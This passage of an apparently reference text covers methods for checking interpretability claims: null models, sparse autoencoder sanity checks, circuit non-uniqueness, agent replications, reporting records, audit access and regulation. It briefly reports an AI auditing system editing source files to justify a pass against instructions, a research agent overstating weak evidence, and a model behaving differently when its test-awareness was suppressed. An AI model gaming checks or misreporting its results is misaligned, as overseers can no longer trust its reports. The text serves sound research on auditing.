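at the input (1, 1). The number is neuron 2's score divided by neuron 1's, and the claim is false if the ratio is 1 or less. The score can be the size of the activation or the drop in output after ablation.

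| Copy of the network | Output | Activations | Ratio | Ablation effects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 and 3 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 1 rescaled by 10 | 7 | 10 and 3 | 0.3 | 4 and 3 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 2 rescaled by 10 | 7 | 1 and 30 | 30 | 4 and 3 | 0.75 |

The ratio ranges from 0.3 to 30 across the copies when measured by activation size, so the claim depends on a convention. Ablation gives a ratio of 0.75 in every copy, and the claim is false at this input.

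The width of the spread depends on how far the auditor rescales, so it helps to also report the smallest factor that reverses the conclusion. Here that factor is 3, because rescaling neuron 1 by more than that puts it ahead. The released models that Kim checked were already close to balance, so a ranking that reverses at a factor of 1.05 is more worrying than one that reverses at 3.

The result also covers only the transformations on the list. Splitting neuron 1 into two copies, each with an output weight of 2, also preserves the function. Removing one copy then lowers the output by 2, which is less than the drop of 3 from removing neuron 2.

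A number can pass this test and still be uninformative. Rescaling never changes the number of layers in a model, but that number doesn't help explain a particular answer. In the example, the ablation ratio is 0.75 at the input (1, 1) and 1.5 at (1, 2), and no rescaling would reveal that the ratio depends on the input. A probe's accuracy may also stay the same under every rotation of the residual stream and be just as high for a network that has learned nothing.

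### Null models

A null model is a comparison case in which the claimed structure should be absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons, it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

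The paper proposes running the whole analysis on B null models as well as on the real network, and computing

p = (1 + number of null results at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 when B is 20. An auditor who tests 12 layers and divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 12 needs at least 239 random networks for any layer to reach significance.

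Different null models rule out different explanations of a result.

| Null model | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | the architecture and the input produce the result without training | whether the network uses what the analysis found |
| Random layers with trained token vectors | the result was already present in the token vectors | which trained layer is responsible |
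| Shuffled labels for a probe | the probe can fit any labels equally well | whether the network only passes on information from the input |
| A network trained on shuffled labels | the explanation ignores how inputs relate to labels | whether the explanation is correct |
| Random concepts, such as groups of unrelated words | the method gives the same result for any group | whether another real concept fits as well |
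| Randomly rotated axes | any direction would do as well as a single neuron | whether the network uses that neuron |

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on networks with random weights and on networks trained on shuffled labels. *The Dead Salmons* uses random weights to test probes. In one experiment, it trains linear probes on BERT's activations to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT. Among probes for parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat probes on the random copies.

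These results show that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of learning unless it exceeds the accuracy of a probe on a random network. A random network still passes on which words are in the text, and a probe can often infer a word's part of speech from the word itself. The results do not show that BERT's other layers lack the information.

In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The probes did better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, so training had added to the geographic information in the token vectors.

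### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each model:

- every weight drawn at random, with the same mean and variance as in the trained matrix;
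- the same, but with the trained token vectors and unembedding left in place;
- the weights that Pythia's developers had saved before training began.

As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so repeats of the same token had different vectors.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. The language model Llama 3.1 70B described each feature, then used the description to judge which examples had the feature's active tokens marked correctly. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored close to 0.5. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower.

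Another measurement did distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens, which measures how widely the activation is spread. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

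Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found learned computations, but they leave open the possibility that autoencoders do find something in trained models.

### Is a random network a fair comparison?

In a forum discussion of these results, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several commenters accepted the measurements but blamed the scoring method. "Activates on this token" is the easiest description for a language model to check, and one commenter noted that all three random-network features shown in the paper's appendix were of this kind. The same commenter cited a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The control produced many single-token features, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for most of the others. Both observations are consistent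 with the entropy measurement.

Heap and colleagues themselves object that a random network still carries out a simple computation, because it preserves some of the structure of its input. An autoencoder that finds this structure may be describing the random network correctly. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly argues that, with some methods and tasks, the architecture alone is enough to produce a plausible saliency map. If a trained and a random network get the same score, the score cannot distinguish learned structure from structure that comes from the input or the architecture, but the explanation of the trained network may still be true.

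Some methods do separate the two. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for interpretable features in the raw coordinates of language models and repeats the search on models with random weights.

| Model | Score with trained weights | Score with random weights | Features detectable in the random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
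| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The gaps are large, but the control used only one random seed. By the formula above, one null model can't give a p-value below 0.5, so testing whether the gaps are significant requires more random copies.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided the objection by using a trained language model and randomizing part of the autoencoder. In some versions, they set the directions that the autoencoder adds together, or the weights that determine when each feature activates, to random values and left them untrained. In another, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random initial values.

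| Measurement | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting given concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits of the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The near ties show that autoencoders can score well on these benchmarks after learning much less than intended. Random directions may still be worse than learned ones, because a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction.

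Korznikov and colleagues also trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

### When several explanations fit

A claim can beat every null model and still be only one of many explanations that fit the evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this with a network that computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons, few enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. The search found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways on average, or 45,543 in total. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 did not count as a new reading, so an arbitrary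 choice of sign does not explain the number.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that, under intervention, behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places in total.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These counts treat circuits that differ by a single connection as different, and they can't be extrapolated to language models. Training the small networks on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer alternative explanations.

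*The Dead Salmons* gives a simple example. An input X is 0 or 1, neurons A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Setting either neuron to 0 and keeping the other reproduces every output. A preference for small circuits doesn't favor either of the two resulting circuits, because they have the same size and exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged.

Two interventions can rule out the one-neuron circuits. When X is set to 0 and A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, so that circuit is wrong. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both neurons. In a large model, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits. If none do, the paper recommends reporting all the remaining explanations.

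Researchers disagree about how much this matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model, and several explanations can do that. Control can still fail if the explanation leaves out a backup. If someone knows only about A and deletes it to stop the network from outputting 1, the output won't change, because B still copies the input.

### Independent reimplementation

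Writing new code from the published description, without copying the original code, may reveal a mismatch between the original code and the published formula. Rerunning the original code does not reveal this kind of error. ROME's released code, for example, would have produced the same collapses every time.

The new result will rarely match exactly, so the auditor needs a tolerance and should choose it before seeing the result. A calculation with no random steps, on the same weights and inputs, should match to within rounding error. Otherwise, the auditor should base the tolerance on the variation between repeated runs with new random seeds and data samples. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, about 95% of the differences between two runs are smaller than 2.8s. With s = 0.02, that threshold is 0.056, so a difference of 0.05 is within the expected variation, but a difference of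 0.10 needs an explanation.

A sparse autoencoder's average score can be stable across random seeds while its individual features change. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) therefore trains the same autoencoder from several seeds and estimates how likely each feature is to reappear.

A fixed percentage is a poor substitute for such a tolerance. In the project where Bai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66, their system flagged a deviation of more than 8% in all three of its runs. The original figure came from the first 20 examples only. If each example contributes one pair of values, the standard error of that correlation is about

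(1 − 0.66²) / √19 = 0.13,

so a gap of 0.06 is well within chance. The undisclosed selection was a real fault in the report, but the gap itself is not evidence against the circuit.

A tolerance can also be too wide for the claim. Suppose a trained network scores 0.80, random networks score 0.76 and the tolerance is 0.05. A new result of 0.76 for the trained network would count as a match, even though it no longer scores higher than the random networks. Here the auditor should reproduce the difference as well as the score.

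A failed reimplementation may also be the auditor's fault. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents reproduce social science results and traced the failures to mistakes by the agents and to papers that left out necessary details.

### Replications and audits by AI agents

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tested whether an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 could repeat six published circuit analyses. They told the agent which components belonged to each circuit, and it designed experiments to find out what each component did. A second model compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones. Agreement was fairly high but usually not perfect, and the agent did about as well as a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

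Some of the disagreements cast doubt on the published labels. One study called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The original study was about the IOI task, so the label may describe the head's behaviour on that task better than its behaviour in general.

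Agreement can also make the agent seem more capable than it is. Claude could list the heads in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit and their functions without running any experiments. To test whether it relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so memory can't account for all of its success. At lower noise levels its accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that it filled in missing information from memory or that enough of the real pattern was still visible.

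Haklay and colleagues therefore added a test that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used the size of the change as the distance between heads and scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are closer to their own group than to the others. They used random groups as the null model.

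| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which is evidence that they reflect real similarities between heads. The groups in the colours circuit are barely separate, with a score of 0.02.

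Another way to avoid memorized or doubtful labels is to test agents on networks with a known mechanism. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) does this with a benchmark based on InterpBench, a collection of transformers trained to contain particular circuits.

Bai and colleagues audited whole research projects, including their code. On average, projects failed 60% of the checks on whether the code ran and did what it should, and 27.3% of the checks on whether plans, results and conclusions agreed. In one attempt to replicate the IOI circuit, a research agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Among the human-written projects, one repository lacked the code for its probes and for its tests against attacks, and another contained a notebook that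 would not open.

Human experts needed 2.2 hours per project on average. The AI system usually took less than 30 minutes for projects by agents and about an hour for projects by people. In early runs, the system sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, even though it had been told not to, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked every change.

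## What to report so that auditors and regulators can check a claim

To repeat an analysis, an auditor needs to know how the researchers took each measurement. Suppose a company has trained a language model to be more honest and reports that "a deception direction at layer 20 is less active after training". The company found the direction by subtracting the model's average activation on honest answers from its average on deceptive ones, and scaled it to length 1. An answer's score is the dot product of its activation with this direction. The average score on a set of deceptive answers fell from 4 to 3.

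The example is hypothetical. With other reasonable choices, the same two models could show a rise.

### Details that could reverse the claim

"Layer 20" is ambiguous. Some software counts layers from 0 and some from 1, and the company could have measured before attention, after it, or after the MLP. It could also have measured before or after normalization. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, the deception direction lies along the first, and training changes a typical vector from (4, 3) to (3, 1). The score falls from 4 to 3. RMSNorm with gains of 1 turns these vectors into (1.13, 0.85) and (1.34, 0.45), so after normalization the score rises. The next part of the model takes the normalized vector as input, so either measurement can be justified.

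Weight processing can have the same effect. If the model uses full layer normalization, a library may centre the writing weights when it loads the model. Centring leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but the two vectors become (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1), and the score rises from 0.5 to 1. If the company centred only the trained model's weights, the score would fall from 4 to 1. The company could do this by accident, because TransformerLens changed its default processing in 2026.

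The first token of a text often has much larger activations than the others. Suppose each answer has ten tokens. Before training, the first token scores 31 and the other nine score 1 each, for an average of 4. After training, the first token scores 12 and the others score 2 each, for an average of 3. If the first token is excluded, the average rises from 1 to 2.

The sign matters if the company computes a new direction for the trained model. If it uses a principal component, whose sign is arbitrary, a rise from 4 to 5 can appear as a fall from 4 to −5. Keeping the old direction avoids this problem, but training can change the direction the model uses. If the new direction is at 60° to the old one, an activation of 5 along the new direction measures only 2.5 along the old one.

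The table shows five more details that could change the result.

| Missing detail | Before training | After training | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 4 | 3, then 4.5 | The company trained the model further before releasing it |
| Centring | 0 | 0 | Subtracting each model's own average score always gives an average of 0 |
| Scale | 4/2 = 2 | 3/1 = 3 | The company divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which also fell |
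| Baseline | 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Honest answers fell further, so the direction now separates the two kinds better |
| Metric | 0 of 10 answers above 5 | 2 of 10 above 5 | Eight answers now score 1 and two score 11 |

Random directions are a useful second baseline. If training shrank every activation by a quarter, the score along any direction would also shrink by a quarter, so a fall from 4 to 3 would not be evidence of a change specific to deception.

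A plot whose colour scale ends at 5 would hide how high the two answers in the last row of the table score. A complete description of the method is not enough if the code does something else, as happened with the composition diagram and ROME.

Even if the fall is real, it doesn't show that the model deceives people less. The company would also have to measure how often the model gives deceptive answers, and test whether changing the activation along this direction changes that rate.

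### A short reporting record

The following record is this reference's own proposal, not an existing standard. The right-hand column shows how the company could fill it in.

| Item | Entry for the deception claim |
|---|---|
| Claim | Average score on 500 deceptive answers is lower after training; an equal or higher score would refute this |
| Model versions | Name, numerical precision and checksum of both weight files |
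| Point of measurement | Residual stream after the MLP of the 20th layer, counting from 1, before the next normalization |
| Weight processing | None; name and version of the library |
| Tokens | Start token present but left out; average over all other tokens of the answer |
| Direction and sign | Deceptive minus honest average, from 1,000 labelled pairs in the original model; positive means deceptive, confirmed on 200 other pairs; same vector for both models |
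| Centring and scale | Nothing subtracted; direction of length 1; average length of the activations in each model |
| Baselines | 500 honest answers; 100 random directions |
| Metric | Average with a 95% confidence interval; share of answers above 5 |
| Plot | Same range for both models, wide enough to include every score |
| Code and raw values | Exact version of the code; score of every answer in both models |
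| Other choices tried | Result of each, including those that weakened the claim |
| Valid for | These two weight files only |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes it.

If the company can't publish everything, the raw scores are especially useful because a reader can use them to recompute the average, try another metric, compare with the honest answers and redraw the plot. But a reader can't tell from the raw scores where the company measured, how it processed the weights or how it chose the sign, so the company has to state these separately.

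### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access in terms that much of the later debate has used. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as certain activations. White-box access covers all weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and tested the model, such as code, documentation and internal results. At the time, outside auditors of leading models mostly had black-box access.

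For the deception claim, these levels allow different checks.

| What the outsider has | What they can check | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Published numbers | Arithmetic, and other metrics if the raw scores are included | Whether the scores came from the stated model |
| Numbers and code | Whether the code matches the described method, including tokens and sign | Whether the company ran this code on the stated weights |
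| Queries that return activations | Scores on new texts, the sign, honest answers and random directions | Whether the company processed the weights first; comparison with a network with random weights |
| Full weights | All of the above, plus function-preserving transformations and interventions | Whether the company deploys the same weights |

Black-box access isn't in the table because it can't test a claim about layer 20, but it can test the behaviour that the claim is supposed to explain. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every informative audit needs at least this access, which shows how the system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. A lower score at layer 20 should do little to reassure an auditor if the trained model gives deceptive answers as often as before.

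Casper and colleagues give an example of how internal access could help an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Testing outputs can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander. But the failure of one type of classifier doesn't prove that the information is absent, as the Othello probes showed.

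*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Each level combines a degree of access with an amount of time.

| Level | Access to the model | Duration | What it could do for the deception claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outputs and logits of several versions | Weeks to a few months | Test for deceptive answers |
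| 2 | Some internals, samples of logs, internal documents | Months | Repeat a sample of the company's own measurements |
| 3 | All weights and training data | Several years | Test the claim on every version, and repeat it after changes |
| 4 | As level 3, with checks on hardware and logs | Continuous | Detect attempts to substitute another model |

The January 2026 proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for companies at the frontier and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At that time, auditors had tried only level 1, in early pilots. So a company could meet the recommended minimum without anyone outside it checking the deception claim.

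Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of one model can still mislead about the company, which may have dozens of versions, including internal ones with fewer safeguards. At level 2, they therefore want auditors to compare statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one. Signatures taken only from the outputs can't distinguish a model from a copy with rotated or rescaled weights, so an auditor checking a claim about internals also needs the checksum.

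### What laws and standards require

None of the laws and guidance documents below specifically requires reporting the layer, the sign, the scale or how the weights were processed, but some of their broader requirements could cover these details.

| Text | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Legal duty | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Legal duty | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
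| California's law on frontier models | Legal duty | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's law on frontier models | Legal duty | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's law on frontier models | Legal duty | Applies from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Published 10 July 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Voluntary | Published September 2025 |

The European Union's AI Act requires documentation from developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models. According to the transparency chapter of the code of practice (European Commission, 2025), some of these duties apply to all such developers, with an exception in the Act. Others, including the duty to document how the developer evaluated the model and what it found, apply only to models with "systemic risk".

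The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a way to comply with the Act, and CSET (2025) describes it as voluntary. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to asking for the details in the record. Developers who sign the code agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding that risk and explain how the developer ran and scored the evaluations. Evaluations must also be reproducible, which the code of practice defines as giving consistent results with the same data, code, computational techniques and conditions.

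A company that uses the deception direction to argue that its model is safe would probably need most of the record to meet this definition. But the code's examples of evaluations, such as question sets and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, don't include measurements of activations. The code also defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so a score at layer 20 is at most indirect evidence of deception.

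The code is more specific about access. Evaluation teams, including independent ones, should get activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate". Developers must also send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. These samples would include the model's answers but not the activations behind the score.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The technical documentation for these systems must cover key design choices, test procedures, metrics and signed test reports. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026). A sign convention or choice of baseline could count as part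 of a test procedure, but the Act doesn't mention either.

California's law (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They can do this in a system card, the document that companies commonly publish with a new model. The company could therefore comply with one sentence about the deception direction.

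The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A claim that reverses when someone includes the start token could be misleading, but the ban exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that chose a common setting without knowing that it affected the result would probably be exempt.

New York's law starts on 1 January 2027. It also requires detailed risk management documents and reports of safety incidents (Davis Polk, *New York Joins California*, 2026), and it gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The regulator might be able to use this power to ask for more technical detail.

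Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, under a law the governor signed in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The threshold for a large developer is revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

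Companies must give Illinois auditors all the materials they need. But the auditors check compliance, so they may have no reason to test the deception claim unless the company's framework relies on it. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report and has no explicit right to the full one. WSGR Data Advisor notes that Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires risk assessment summaries to be machine-readable. A record like the one above would suit this format because software could flag missing entries.

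**International standards.** ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO, 2025) is a technical specification on explaining AI systems. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. According to BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*, its scope is to describe methods of explanation and offer guidance on which ones suit which purpose. This could help a company choose a method, but the scope doesn't mention recording measurement settings.

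### What companies disclose in system cards

Companies already publish claims like the hypothetical one. In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that internal features related to fake or suspicious content had become more active during training. It also reported that when it suppressed the model's representations of being in a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. The second experiment is stronger evidence because it links an internal change to behaviour.

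The card describes these experiments and plots their results. Outsiders can check whether the description matches the plots, but they can't recompute the values because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights or activations. This level of access is the first row of the table above.

### Precedents from other fields

A sign error in crystallography led to five retractions. Crystallographers work out the shape of a protein from the way its crystals scatter X-rays. Starting in 2001, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published several structures of proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes. A program written in the group swapped two columns of data, which reversed the sign of the differences between them. As a result, the calculated structures had the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one.

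The mistake came to light in 2006, after another group published a very different structure of a related protein. Chang and his colleagues then retracted three papers in *Science* and two in other journals. Their notice explained that the refinement method had still given reasonable values for the wrong structures. A good fit therefore didn't rule out an error, just as a faulty composition score still picked out the induction circuit.

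Crystallographers now have more ways to check such work. Since 2008, the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of protein structures, has required researchers to deposit processed X-ray data along with a structure. It also produces a validation report comparing each structure's quality measures with those of other entries, and many journals ask for this report during peer review. But if a program swaps the columns before the researchers deposit the data, a check on the deposited data may miss the error. Similarly, if the company behind the deception claim publishes raw scores from a program that uses the wrong sign, a check on those scores may miss the error.

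Brain imaging has two conventions for displaying left and right. Radiologists usually view a scan as if facing the patient, so the left side of the brain appears on the right of the picture. Other researchers often show it the other way round. The older Analyze file format didn't reliably record which way round a scan was. Its successor, NIfTI, stores the orientation, but this information can be missing or wrong.

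In 2020, Daniel Glen and colleagues reported that left-right flips were surprisingly common in public collections of brain scans. Brains are nearly symmetrical, so people rarely notice a flip by eye. The researchers' software tries to align two scans of the same person, first as they are and then with one mirrored. If the mirrored version fits better, one of the files probably has the wrong orientation.

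Brain imaging also has reporting guidelines, including a detailed 2016 set from a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping. They ask researchers to describe how they acquired, processed and analysed their scans. These descriptions help others repeat a study, but researchers who follow the guidelines carefully can still publish a flipped result if a file contains the wrong orientation. For the deception claim, the equivalent of Glen's check is to score a few labelled answers and confirm that the deceptive ones get higher scores. The program that computes the scores could do this every time it runs.

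### Objections

**Secrecy.** A company may not want to reveal how many layers its model has or how it trained the model. Most of the record, such as the sign, the treatment of the start token and the range of a plot, reveals neither and has little commercial value. For a sensitive entry such as the layer, the company could publish "about halfway through the model" and give the exact number only to an auditor. California has a similar arrangement. Developers can redact trade secrets, but they must explain why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full information for five years. The company could also publish a checksum of the complete record so that an auditor can later confirm it hasn't changed.

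Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, one at level 2 about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These audits cover much more than one claim. The record should cost little to produce, because the company had to choose all of these settings to run the analysis. In the example, the raw values are 1,000 scores for deceptive answers and 1,000 for honest ones. Repeating the analysis with other choices costs more, but if the company has saved the activations, it can change the metric, baseline or scale without running the model again.

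The objection that disclosure could expose a model's weights has more force, because anyone who stole them could use the model without its safeguards. Activations can also reveal weights. If an outsider can see both the input and the output of a matrix that takes 4,096 numbers, 4,096 independent examples are enough to work out the whole matrix. Casper and colleagues give a similar warning and suggest a process for settling disputes over risky requests.

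But an auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe de facto white-box access, where auditors send their own programs to the company's servers and get back only the results. To check the deception claim, the server could return one score per answer, which reveals far less than the full activations would. Auditors could also develop their code on a mock model first, or work at the company's offices. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested an evaluation system that protects both sides' secrets, though only on small models that were not in production.

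A company can fill in every row of the record and still make a false claim. It could also try 20 combinations of settings and report only the one with the largest fall. The row for other choices doesn't prevent this, because the company can leave results out. Auditors can make such selective reporting harder by choosing some settings themselves. For example, an auditor could pick a new set of answers, include the start token, measure after normalization, and check whether the score still falls. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to define their own metrics instead of only confirming the company's.

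Whether auditors can check a claim depends on their skills. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that the Illinois law leaves open who will perform its audits. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm might meet both requirements without employing anyone who knows that the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with endorsements for specialties, and a separate body to oversee the auditors. An endorsement for interpretability could include a practical test in which candidates have to find a known sign error in a claim.
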